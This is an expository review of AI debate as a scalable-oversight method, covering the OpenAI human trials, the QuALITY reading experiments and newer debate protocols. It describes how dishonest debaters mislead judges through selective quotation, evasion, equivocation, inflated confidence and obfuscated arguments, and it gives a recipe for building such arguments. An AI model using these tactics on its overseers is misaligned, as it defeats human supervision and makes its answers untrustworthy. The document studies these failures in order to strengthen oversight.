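# How human judges of AI debates are misled by persuasive but wrong arguments

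## What the judge of an AI debate does, and how we can tell that the judge was misled

In an AI debate, two debaters argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than they do chooses between the answers. The debaters are AI systems or people standing in for them. Researchers study debate as a form of scalable oversight, a set of methods that let people supervise AI systems whose work they cannot check unaided. The judge's choice, called the verdict, can settle the question and can also serve as a reward for training the debaters.

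Debate was proposed in response to a weakness in a common way of training language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and the first model learns to produce outputs that rate highly. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces the human rater with an AI model. Both methods reward whatever the rater approves of, including wrong answers the rater mistakes for right ones. Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing what the designers wanted to encourage. Judge hacking is reward hacking in which a model exploits a judge's errors instead of being right, and the model can do this without intending to deceive. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that if raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones,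 RLHF trains models to sound truthful whether or not they are. Debate addresses this by adding an opponent who gains by exposing false claims.

### The game and its central assumption

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes debate as a zero-sum game. Two debaters see a question and each states an answer, then they take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as to reward whoever said the most useful true thing. Training pushes each debater to maximise its own chance of winning. After training, users can skip the debate and take the opening answer, since a well-trained debater should open with the answer it can best defend.

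"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of choosing a holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes two weeks. The judge sees only this single line of argument, not every consideration for and against the two places. If both debaters are strong, the line they chose is evidence about all the lines they left out.

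An analogy from complexity theory shows how far this could stretch a judge. Replace the human with a fast algorithm $H$ that accepts or rejects a claim. Alone, $H$ can settle only those questions $q$ that it can compute directly. If Alice may supply evidence $x$ and Bob may answer with $y$, then Alice wins when

$$\exists x\, \forall y\; H(q,x,y)=1,$$

that is, when some opening of hers survives every possible reply. Each extra round adds another layer of "there exists" and "for all". If the number of rounds may grow polynomially with the size of the question, the game covers PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, which theorists believe to be far larger than what $H$ can solve alone.

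Suppose Alice states how many primes lie below some enormous number, and how many lie in each half of the range. If her total is false, at least one of the half counts must be false too, and Bob names it. They keep halving the range until they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. This setup assumes that the judge's final check is correct. It also idealises the debaters. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) note in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the original framework assumed an honest debater could simulate an exponential number of steps, and they design protocols that need only a polynomial number.

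With human judges, debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Debaters are rewarded for winning, with no separate reward for telling the truth, so a lie makes a debater lose only when the opponent can expose it and the judge recognises that it has been exposed. If that usually happens, Irving and colleagues hope that honesty will be the best strategy for both sides at every Nash equilibrium, meaning every pair of strategies where neither debater can gain by changing only their own. If it usually doesn't, the same reward encourages lying, and stronger debaters will lie better.

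Whether people can judge debates well is an empirical question, and there are reasons to doubt that they can. People suffer from belief bias, the tendency to grade an argument by whether they already accept its conclusion. They may also lose track of a long debate even when they could check each step separately. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) suggests that debate might improve the reasoning of judges above some threshold of ability and magnify the biases of judges below it. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) studies the same uncertainty with a formal model of debate. The doubt remains, since *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reports that a side can shift verdicts in its favor by using interventions that induce bias.

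### A debate that the true answer loses

In an invented example, two debaters have read a story about a long space flight, and the judge has not. The question is why the captain locks the greenhouse. The correct answer is that the captain expects the hungry crew to eat everything in it, and the wrong answer is that the captain suspects that the plants carry an infection. The debater assigned to defend the correct answer is called honest and the other is called dishonest, whatever either of them believes.

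The honest debater quotes a line about forty days of rations and sixty days of flight. The dishonest debater quotes one line saying that two of the crew were coughing by morning, and another saying that the captain let nobody into the greenhouse, "not even the doctor". This debater argues that coughing followed by a sealed room means a quarantine, and that short rations are just the background to the whole voyage. The honest debater replies by repeating the line about rations. Neither side mentions a later passage in which the doctor traces the cough to dust from an air filter. The judge has read many stories about infected ships and chooses infection as the answer.

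Every quotation in this debate is genuine. The dishonest debater won by choosing lines that fit a familiar plot and leaving out the line that contradicts it. This is a misleading move, which is a feature of an argument that raises its chance of winning without making its answer more likely to be true. Still, the lie was easy to refute, because the honest debater had access to the filter passage throughout. An alert judge might also have wondered why a quarantine would keep out the doctor.

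### Questions whose answers the experimenters know

Debate is meant for questions that people cannot otherwise answer, so in real use nobody could tell that the judge had chosen wrongly. Experimenters therefore pick questions whose answers they know and keep those answers from the judge. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* proposes that people play the AI debaters as well as the judge, and lists what a good task requires. The wrong answer has to be plausible, and a full proof of the right one has to be too long to fit into the debate. The judge also needs something to check, which rules out questions such as the result of a coin toss that only the debaters saw. The honest side must not win through human "tells" such as hesitation. Michael and colleagues found that dishonest debaters often took longer to write, so their software withheld each round's speeches from the judge until both debaters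 had submitted theirs.

Most of these experiments give the debaters an advantage over the judge by letting them read a source text that the judge cannot. Irving and colleagues had suggested using this advantage in knowledge as a substitute for an AI system's ability to outthink people. They also suggested assigning one debater to lie, although in their full proposal debaters choose their own answers and may agree.

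The questions usually come from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset by Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021). They hired 22 writers to read whole passages, averaging about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and write questions with four answer options. Other people then tried each question with 40 seconds to skim the passage and five more to answer. The HARD subset contains the 3,360 questions, out of 6,737, that most of these people got wrong. Readers without a time limit reached 93.5% accuracy on the full set, by majority vote, and 89.1% on HARD. A judge who struggles with a HARD question therefore usually does so because they haven't read the passage, rather than because the question itself is too difficult.

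Michael and colleagues turned these questions into debates by keeping the correct option and the wrong option that careful readers had most often named as the best distractor. They used only science-fiction stories so that general knowledge would help little. In 91% of debates, the judge's opening estimate was between 45% and 55%. Each debater could write 750 characters per turn, of which 250 could be quotation, so a round revealed at most about 1.8% of an average story. Some studies hid less of the text. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) points out that earlier work had let judges see the story for a short time.

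A verified quote is a passage that the software confirms is copied word for word from the source. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) explain in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* that their debates depend on this check because the dishonest debater could otherwise invent a different story in which the wrong answer is right. But the check covers only the wording, so it would have passed every line in the greenhouse debate. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, object more broadly that hiding a text from the judge is an artificial handicap. Future AI systems will probably also differ from their supervisors in reasoning and skill, and a judge who copes well without the text may still struggle with an argument that is too hard to follow.

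The main measure is judge accuracy, the share of verdicts that pick the correct answer. With two equally likely answers, guessing gives 50%. The highest accuracy judges can realistically reach is below 100%, because some questions are ambiguous or have the wrong answer marked as correct. Michael and colleagues put this limit at about 92.5% for their questions.

Accuracy treats a judge who leans slightly the wrong way like one who is wrong and certain. Calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches how often the judge is right, picks up the difference. Suppose a judge gives ten answers at 90% confidence and gets seven right. That is a gap of 20 points. The expected calibration error groups judgments into bands of confidence and averages the gaps, weighting each band by its size:

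$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b\bigr|.$$

To encourage judges to report their confidence honestly, Michael and colleagues scored each judge by $\log_2 p - 0.05t$, where $p$ is the probability the judge finally gave to the correct answer and $t$ is the number of times the judge prolonged the debate. Ignoring the length penalty, a judge who stays at 50% scores −1. A judge at 90% scores about −0.15 if right and about −3.3 if wrong, so a judge who overstates their confidence risks losing more than they could gain. The difference between being unsure and being confidently wrong also matters for safety, because Irving and colleagues regard an honest admission of ignorance as acceptable and successful lies as potentially disastrous.

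### What debate has to beat

A figure for judge accuracy means little without a comparison, and the usual one is consultancy. A single adviser, assigned the correct answer half of the time, argues to the judge without an opponent. The judge may ask questions but has no one to contradict the replies. If the judge agrees with an honest adviser in a share $a$ of cases and with a dishonest one in a share $d$, then

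$$\text{accuracy}=\tfrac{1}{2}(a+1-d).$$

If half the advice is honest, a judge who always agrees is right exactly 50% of the time, however good the adviser. A judge who accepts 90% of honest advice and 40% of dishonest advice is right 75% of the time.

Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which the model argues for falsehoods as readily as for truths, but they acknowledge that a real RLHF model may be right more than half of the time. For this reason, Kenton and colleagues say consultancy is probably a weak baseline. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, add that it can be artificially weak when the adviser has to defend an answer it would not endorse. *Open consultancy* proposes letting the AI choose its side. *Confirmation bias* (2025) discusses another variant, double consultancy, in which the judge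 gets a case for each answer but the advisers do not respond to each other. Comparing debate with double consultancy isolates the effect of rebuttal.

Two other baselines leave out the adviser. In the first, an unaided judge sees only the question and the options. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) applies the same idea to people who may already know something about the topic, by measuring each judge's accuracy on it before the debate. In the second, the judge sees the debaters' quotations but not their arguments.

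The choice of baseline matters, as some invented figures show. Suppose unaided judges are right 50% of the time, judges in consultancy 70%, judges in debate 80%, and judges given only the quotations 85%. Debate beat consultancy, so replacing a lone adviser with two opponents helped. Debate also beat the unaided judge, so the transcript gave judges useful information, though almost any genuine extract from a story they couldn't read would do that. But judges did five points worse in debate than with the quotations alone, so the debaters' arguments were on balance misleading. Someone who made only the first two comparisons would credit the arguments with a benefit that came from the quotations.

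When the judge was a model, Khan and colleagues found higher accuracy with quotations alone than with quotations plus arguments. They kept the arguments partly because human judges would find them more natural, but they did not report the same comparison for human judges. Elasky and colleagues suspect that some of the gains in hidden-text experiments come from fetching evidence rather than from better checking. Kenton and colleagues would see strong evidence for debate if judges who saw a debate clearly did better than unaided judges, or even matched judges who had the whole article.

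### Why a verdict was wrong

A judge can reach a wrong verdict without being persuaded by the dishonest debater, because the honest debater argued badly or the judge was careless. All three causes contributed in the greenhouse debate, where the dishonest debater exploited a familiar plot, the honest debater left out the passage about the filter, and the judge overlooked the locked-out doctor. A rough test of what caused a wrong verdict is to ask which single change would have reversed it.

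A judge can side with the liar because of a simple misunderstanding rather than a clever lie. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes an informal debate between experts in theoretical computer science in which this happened. The lay judge misunderstood the question, and the honest debater did not correct the mistake because they did not know what the judge was thinking.

Michael et al. and Khan et al. both reviewed the wrong verdicts in their experiments and labelled the causes. Their labels include key evidence that the honest debater failed to use, clear arguments that the judge overlooked, and false intuitions of the judge's that the dishonest debater exploited. A verdict can have several labels, so the percentages for the labels add up to more than 100 and do not show how much each cause contributed. Hindsight is also a problem, because someone who knows the right answer and has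 the story open will nearly always find a quotation that the honest debater should have used.

These causes need different remedies. If judges stop too early, the rules could make them wait another round. Missed evidence should become rarer as debaters improve, though Michael and colleagues concede that dishonest debaters would improve too. A misleading tactic that works on attentive judges despite a competent opponent is more serious, because it may still work when both debaters are more skilled.

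Tracking how the judge's opinion changes during the debate gives better evidence of such a move. Irving and colleagues suggested asking judges for their opinion after different statements, and Michael and colleagues recorded the judge's probability at every turn, which shows when a judge swung toward the wrong answer. But something else in the same speech might have caused the swing. The cleanest test is to randomly assign judges to see a debate with the move or the same debate without it. The difference in accuracy between the two groups measures the move's effect.

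## Early debates between people, and arguments too tangled to refute

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell called for debates in which people play every part. They argued that social scientists could run these experiments immediately, and that if debate failed, developers would still have time to choose another method. They had already tried a few informal games at the AI company OpenAI. In one, two debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog and argued about which it was, drawing rectangles for a judge who could not see the picture. At the end, each debater could reveal a single pixel. The honest debater usually won, but Irving and Askell put little weight on that result. A judge could ruin the game by giving each debater 15 seconds to list details, because a person inventing a picture can't do that quickly.

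They also worried that the debaters might lie badly, which would make debate look safer than it is. Debate has to hold up against the best available liars, and a physicist recruited for an experiment may have no practice in lying.

### The OpenAI trials

OpenAI announced *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* together with job openings for people to run the experiments, and a team there held debates in the second half of 2019. *Writeup*, a forum post from early 2020 by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes these debates. Researchers and paid contractors played the honest and dishonest debaters.

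At first the debaters took turns writing statements of up to 350 characters, with almost no other rules. The team planned to show the transcripts to workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. It would compare the workers' accuracy after reading a debate with their accuracy before reading anything and after reading a single explanation of either the right or the wrong answer. The workers tended to rush, so the team switched to clever, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate. The debates still didn't work reliably.

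So the team gave up on statistical comparisons and instead aimed for judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. It also wanted everyone involved to feel that the dishonest side had a fundamental disadvantage. The team tested the rules mostly on its own members until the rules seemed likely to meet that standard.

The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require a careful grasp of concepts but little mathematics. In one, a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts, and the reader must say what happens to the water level. It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and the trapped air weighs almost nothing. The team had also tried questions about a text hidden from the judge, but preferred physics because its ideas were unfamiliar and confusing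 to judges. Some puzzles did not work as debate questions. Nobody on the team could explain a strange behaviour of slinkies that was clearly visible in videos, and while preparing dishonest cases for several other questions, the team found that the "wrong" answer was reasonable.

Judges recruited later through Positly, another online service, were often inattentive, so the team began to accept only people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly but got at least one easy physics question wrong. This selected careful readers who would still find the debates hard.

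All of this comes from the organisers' observations rather than controlled measurement. They changed the rules, the judges and the questions as they went, sometimes played both sides themselves, and published no figures comparing judge accuracy with and without a given rule. Their account is good evidence that a determined debater can find the tactics below, but it doesn't show how often each tactic works.

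### How dishonest debaters escaped, and the rules written to stop them

The simplest tactic was to evade questions. In a debate about the ice puzzle, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand what "varying" meant and replied with a new question. Judges lost track of which objections the debaters had answered. In many debates, both people repeated the most appealing part of their case instead of narrowing in on a disagreement, as they were supposed to.

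Barnes and colleagues responded with structured rounds. Each debater supports a position with two to four short claims, within a limit of 250 characters, and then lists objections to the opponent's claims. The opponent must concede or challenge each objection. The next round is only about one challenged objection, so debaters can no longer change the subject. Whoever wins the last round wins the debate.

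Dishonest debaters also gained an advantage by choosing the framework. They broke the problem down in the wrong way, then made statements that were individually true but, within that framework, pointed to the wrong answer. Honest debaters seemed to do worse when they spent the debate attacking the framework than when they built a case. The team therefore had both sides write at the same time, so that each had to present an argument and could attack the other's.

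Ambiguity was harder to deal with, and the narrow rounds made it worse. One dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes from a melting iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice together with its air, whose displacement doesn't change, or only the remaining ice, whose displacement increases without making the water spill. The debater used the first meaning when challenged on the spilling and the second when challenged on the displacement. The honest debater had 250 characters to explain the switch to someone who didn't know the physics, and this often failed. The judge couldn't just punish vagueness, because honest debaters are also vague at that length.

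The remedy was cross-examination. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the organisers save a copy of that debater. The opponent can later question the copy, which does not know what has happened since, and quote its answers to the judge.

The earlier prime-counting game shows the effect. A dishonest debater says that there are five primes up to 10, and that two of them lie "between 5 and 10". There are actually four (2, 3, 5 and 7). If "between" includes 5, the second claim is true, but the debater has counted 5 in both halves of the range. If it excludes 5, the claim is false because only 7 is left. The honest debater asks the copy which meaning it intended before deciding whether to attack that claim or the way the halves add up. If several copies give different answers, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction.

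People can't be copied as AI systems can, so the team devised substitutes for copying. The debaters could tell each other in good faith how they would answer, and replay the debate from an earlier point whenever an answer came as a surprise. Alternatively, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate could answer. In the complexity-theory analogy, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose proofs are exponentially long. Barnes and colleagues say only that cross-examination seemed to help actual judges.

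Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, a second post from December 2020, list further loopholes, several of which the new structure had opened:

- A set of true claims could carry a false implication, and the honest debater had no single false claim to pick for the next round. The team added a standing question to every round, about which answer the claims really supported, and allowed debaters to continue on that.
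- Debaters could quarrel endlessly over whether a loosely worded claim counted as "true". Judges now decided which of two answers to a question was better.
- When chance decided who chose the next topic, a dishonest debater could keep returning to the same question so that the debate never ended. The team made debaters pay a little of their score for the right to choose, and stopped the debate when neither would pay.
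- Overconfidence paid. Suppose that a claim has a 98% chance of being true and the dishonest debater says 99.99%. If the judge simply rewards whoever was closer, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. The team switched to logarithmic scoring, as in the rule described earlier for judges. The honest figure then costs about 0.14 bits on average and the inflated one about 0.27.
- An honest debater might know that A and B can't both be true without knowing which is false. Giving each a 50% chance hides this knowledge. The revised rules let the debater say that B has no chance of being true if A is.

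### A flaw that neither debater can find

These rules all assume that the honest debater can identify the mistake. Barnes found an exception while arguing both sides of a puzzle about how far water squirts from two pipes. The honest side was confident that the distances were equal, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side used the Bernoulli principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that one pipe would squirt further. Barnes was fairly sure this argument was wrong but could not say which step was at fault.

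Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument. It is a long argument for a false conclusion, with only a few bad steps, built so that both debaters know it must fail somewhere but neither can tell where. Their simplest example uses factoring, where one can prove that a number has factors without finding any.

Dividing $2^{p-1}$ by an odd prime $p$ always leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing $2^{90}$ by 91 leaves 64, so 91 isn't prime, but the calculation doesn't show that 91 equals 7 × 13. A dishonest debater who says that 91 is prime can make two claims, that no number from 2 to 5 divides it and that no number from 6 to 9 does. (Larger numbers need no check, because a number that isn't prime always has a factor other than 1 that is no bigger than its square root.) One of the two claims must be false, and with a number as small as 91, anybody can find out which.

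The next example replaces 91 with RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes. Both debaters can run a test of this kind to learn that factors exist, but neither has the computing power to find them. The debate then goes as follows.

1. The dishonest debater splits the possible factors into two ranges, chosen so that the factor seems equally likely to be in either, and claims that each is empty.
2. The honest debater must challenge one claim and can only guess. Half of the time the guess lands on the claim that is true.
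3. The dishonest debater splits the challenged range again, and the honest debater guesses again.
4. When the range is small enough, the judge checks it. Unless every guess was right, the judge finds no factor there and rules for the dishonest debater.

After 20 rounds, the chance that the honest debater is still on track to find the factor is $1/2^{20}$, or less than one in a million. Exhausting the candidates would take about a thousand rounds.

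Barnes and Christiano don't think that this particular trick would succeed. An honest debater could explain to the judge that testing for primality is easy and factoring is hard, so the failure to find a factor in some range means very little. They think that other obfuscated arguments have no such giveaway, and they offer a recipe for making them. To defend a false claim $F$, choose a statement $A$ that is about 50% likely to be true, and assert both "$A$" and "if $A$ then $F$". If $A$ is false, the error is in the first assertion, and if $A$ is true it is in the "if". Then defend each assertion in the same way, using new statements. After $d$ rounds of splitting there are $2^d$ claims, of which exactly one is false, so for any given claim

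$$\Pr(\text{true}) = 1-2^{-d}.$$

Seven rounds produce 128 claims, each 99.2% likely to be true. An honest debater can object to any one of them only by saying that it has a small chance of being wrong.

Honest arguments are often long and fall apart if one step fails, so a judge can't safely distrust every argument like that. When Barnes and Christiano wrote out honest cases for their physics questions, one had about 30 claims before they had expanded half of it. To side with the honest debater on a final claim, the judge often needed to be at least 99% sure, which they thought was too demanding. A dishonest opponent of such a case can also claim there must be a mistake somewhere. Spot checks barely help, since every step of the honest argument passes and nearly every step of the obfuscated one does. An expert may sense that an argument is suspicious because it sets the problem up in a messy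 way, but intuition from years of practice is hard to justify to a layperson.

It is unclear how common this would be. Barnes and Christiano report that, as far as they could tell, they could build such arguments for all of the physics questions they were studying. A reader asked whether they had shown the transcripts to other experts to see if anyone could find the flaws, and the answer was "not systematically". Someone better at physics might therefore have found some of them. But AI systems could be better than people at hiding flaws.

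The greenhouse judge in the earlier example could have done better by being more alert. Here the judge checks the final claim correctly but still reaches the wrong verdict, because the debate ended on the wrong claim. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can be trusted only for arguments that are small enough to search, or robust enough that a false conclusion would require many errors.

### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

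One option is to make the debaters write out the entire argument in steps that a person can check, as the doubly-efficient protocols of 2023 do. That gives up the main attraction of debate, that the judge would need to look at only a small part of the argument. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, still narrow the debate to a small part but no longer require the opponent to find the flaw.

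Their debaters have different jobs. Alice, the prover, states an answer and splits it into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only says how likely each subclaim is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim on which she thinks Bob is wrong and says whether his figure is too high or too low. She splits that subclaim in turn, and so on until a human judges the last one. In each round Alice earns

$$a\,(v-\hat p),$$

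where $\hat p$ is Bob's earlier probability for the claim, $a$ is $+1$ if she called it too low and $-1$ if she called it too high, and $v$ is 1 or 0. In the final round $v$ is the human's judgment. Before that, it is the answer that follows from Bob's own probabilities for the new subclaims, so he also loses if he contradicts himself. Whatever Alice earns, Bob loses.

Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice picks one and says that 90% is too low. If a human checked it immediately, Alice would gain 0.1 nine times out of ten and lose 0.9 once, which averages to zero. Saying "too high" also averages to zero. Hiding the flaw from Bob doesn't help Alice, because she now has to know where it is to gain anything on average.

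Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice can secure a minimum average reward against any Bob, however much computing power he has. They also prove that, for any strategy a dishonest Alice adopts, some Bob can keep her average reward below that minimum without doing much more computation than she does, provided that each split has only a few subclaims. If training reaches the equilibrium of this game, Alice answers nearly all questions correctly.

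The guarantee for an honest Alice rests on two assumptions. She must actually know the answers to the subclaims, and her argument must be stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts cause only a limited doubt about the whole. More exactly, an argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being changed,

$$\Pr(\text{the conclusion changes}) \le \rho\,\varepsilon.$$

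Suppose the conclusion about a drug is whatever most studies support. If two thirds find that the drug works, a sixth of all the studies would have to be wrong to eliminate the majority, and $\rho$ is 4. If 50 out of 99 do, a single error is enough, and $\rho$ is 50. In a proof where all $q$ steps must hold, $\rho$ equals $q$.

The protocol's guarantee against a dishonest Alice holds even without stability, but an honest Alice whose only argument is long and delicate will also lose. These are the honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano could not tell apart from obfuscated ones, so the protocol removes the liar's advantage but doesn't help the honest debater win with them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving mathematical subclaims to proof-checking software and using debate where evidence accumulates, as in empirical science.

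The result also holds only on average over many questions, so it doesn't guarantee a correct verdict in any particular debate. The proof that a good enough Bob exists uses a procedure that needs the true answers, which leaves open whether training would find him. A July 2026 revision corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier version, caused by how that version defined stability.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer protocol that removes some of these limits for the same class of problems. Bob wins outright if he shows that Alice's argument depends too much on single subclaims. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument. In the example with two thirds of the studies, if the conclusion is false, he has at least a one in four chance of picking a false subclaim. Over three rounds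 of such splits, that chance becomes at least 1 in 64, and about 190 repeated debates would give a 95% chance of catching the lie. With 99 studies in each split, a full search would cover 970,299 claims. The guarantee applies to each question separately, and each debater does best by being honest, whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can use human judgment only by asking questions and receiving answers. Such protocols therefore cannot handle fragile arguments unless researchers assume something more about how people judge.

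Nobody has yet shown that training produces the behaviour in these proofs. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models (1 to 8 billion parameters) on prover-estimator debates about QuALITY passages, with larger models in place of the human judge. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover barely changed. Its subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the game's incentives and what models can learn from this kind of training. They may be right, but experiments on models this weak can't settle it. The results are evidence that the protocol is hard to train, but they provide almost no evidence about obfuscation, because the experiment included no arguments with deliberately hidden flaws.

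In these proofs, the human's answer to the last small claim is also correct by definition. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave systematic human error to future work. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute, treats a solution to obfuscated arguments and good human input as separate requirements for a safety case built on debate.

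## One-turn and two-turn debates that did not make readers more accurate

The OpenAI trials had no comparison group, so they couldn't show whether judges did better with a debate than without one. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, based mainly at New York University, ran that comparison in 2022, with people writing all of the arguments. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, they gave readers one argument for each of two answers. These readers were no more accurate than readers who saw only the supporting quotations. A follow-up later that year added rebuttals, and accuracy still didn't improve.

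The team wanted to know whether people could reliably answer questions about a story without spending the roughly 20 minutes it takes to read. *A Small Negative Result on Debate* (Bowman, 2022), a forum post by one of the researchers, describes reading time as a stand-in for expertise. The team hired skilled human writers because the language models of the time handled long texts badly.

### One argument for each answer

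The questions came from a draft of QuALITY, each reduced to the correct option and one wrong option. A wrong option qualified if at least three of five hurried readers had picked it, or if more than half of the people who read the whole text had named it the best distractor. The team tested 24 applicants from the freelancing site Upwork and hired 14 experienced writers. For each question, a writer defended one answer in at most 500 characters and attached one to three snippets from the story, each up to 250 characters.

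Nobody told the writers which answers were correct, though anyone who had read the story could usually tell. Whenever a judge chose their answer, they earned a bonus of 10 cents if it was correct and 50 cents if it was wrong. The bonus was larger for wrong answers because they are harder to defend. The published dataset contains 2,944 arguments about 112 texts, with half of the arguments supporting correct answers.

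One question was about what showed the humility of a space pilot named Si Pond. The correct answer is that he didn't realise people at a fashionable bar would treat him as a celebrity. The wrong answer is his behaviour at a banquet where he received a gold watch. The writer defending the wrong answer quoted lines showing that Pond was content to retire on little money and would have preferred a more tangible reward than the watch. These quotations are genuine, but none describes how he behaved at the banquet. The opposing writer didn't point this out, because neither writer was replying to the other.

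The judges were 194 workers on Mechanical Turk who had scored above 90% on a short reading test. They could study the question and the two answers for as long as they liked. Then a 90-second timer started and the whole passage appeared, either alone, with the snippets, or with the snippets and the arguments. Clicking on a snippet showed the judge its place in the passage. When the timer ran out, judges had 30 more seconds to choose an answer. Each judge alternated between the three conditions but never judged the same question in more than one. About a tenth of the tasks were attention checks with an obvious answer, and the median worker got 89% of those right.

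An appendix gives the accuracies, divided according to how the wrong option had qualified.

| Why the team chose the wrong option | Passage only | Passage and snippets | Passage, snippets and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both reasons (about half of the questions) | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| Hurried readers picked it | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Full readers named it the best distractor | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

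In every row, the snippets helped by about 4 to 10 points, but judges who also saw the arguments did about 2 to 5 points worse than judges who saw only the snippets. Parrish and colleagues conclude that the arguments had no clear effect. Debate would have seemed modestly helpful if it had been compared only with the bare passage.

The dataset covers 1,472 questions, and three workers judged each question in each condition, for about 4,400 verdicts per condition. With that many verdicts, chance would rarely shift the difference between two conditions by more than about two points, though the margin is somewhat wider because each worker gave many verdicts. The experiment was therefore large enough to detect a five-point benefit from the arguments, but a slight harm would be harder to detect.

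Many judges may have barely read the arguments. The median judge took 54 seconds with snippets alone and 57 seconds with both snippets and arguments. Two full-length arguments total about 170 words and take about 40 seconds to read, so judges must have skimmed them, skipped them or read them instead of searching the story. In a later survey of 91 workers, 51 said they used the arguments, 21 said they ignored them from the start or after finding them too misleading, and 19 gave unclear answers. Workers who reported reading the snippets were significantly more accurate than those who didn't. Neither reading the arguments nor mistrusting them made a significant difference to accuracy.

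Ignoring both arguments is a reasonable defence for a judge who can't tell which one is misleading. But it also discards whatever the honest writer contributed, and makes the debate little more than a way to find relevant passages.

A similar result appeared when people checked whether statements were true. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) compared a single model-written explanation with a pair of explanations, one for and one against the statement. The pair made people more accurate when the single explanation was wrong and less accurate when it was right. People shown the pair were not significantly more accurate than people shown passages retrieved from a reference source.

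### Longer arguments won more often

Parrish and colleagues also examined which features of an argument were associated with winning. They compared how often judges chose each answer after seeing the arguments and how often they chose it from the passage alone. Every ten extra words in an argument were associated with a gain of 1.2 percentage points for its answer. Every extra snippet was associated with a gain of 4.2 points, or 2.8 points when judges saw the snippets without the arguments. The researchers also looked for particular words that distinguished the winning arguments but found no clear pattern.

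Suppose that an honest and a dishonest writer each produce 40 words and two snippets, and 70% of judges choose the correct answer. The dishonest writer then expands the argument to 80 words, which is close to the character limit. Each extra ten words lowers judges' accuracy by 1.2 percentage points, so the 40 extra words lower it by 4.8 points, to about 65%. A third snippet would lower it by another 4.2 points, to about 61%. If the honest writer had made these additions instead, accuracy would have risen to about 79%.

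Arguments for correct answers were not significantly longer than arguments for wrong ones, so judges could not use length to tell which answer was true. In this respect, length fits the definition of a misleading move. It also helped honest and dishonest writers about equally often, so its effects on average accuracy could largely cancel out. Extra snippets are harder to classify because a second relevant passage can be a real reason to believe an answer.

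These figures are associations. The writers chose how much to write, and longer arguments may have won because they contained better reasons. Discussing more snippets also takes more words, so adding the two effects, as in the example, may count part of the advantage twice. Later experiments deliberately varied verbosity to test its effect.

### A rebuttal, more time and the option to abstain

The first arguments did not respond to each other, so in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) paid professional writers to write counter-arguments. Each counter-argument answered one existing argument and could include new snippets. A writer defending the correct answer earned 20 cents when a judge chose it, and a writer defending a wrong answer earned 75 cents when the judge chose it or abstained.

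One example, which the team picked at random, is about an alien ship carrying human captives. The question is what the ship's main concern is. In both answers, the ship wants to deliver the captives unharmed, but the correct answer has them going to its master and the wrong one has them going to bounty hunters who are after them.

In the dishonest argument, the writer quotes the ship's machine, which says that its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged, and argues that wanting captives unharmed is typical of bounty hunters. The quotation is real and also appears in the honest argument, but the bounty hunters are invented. In the honest rebuttal, the writer points out that the story never mentions any bounty hunters and quotes the machine's explanation that its masters "merely wish to question and examine you".

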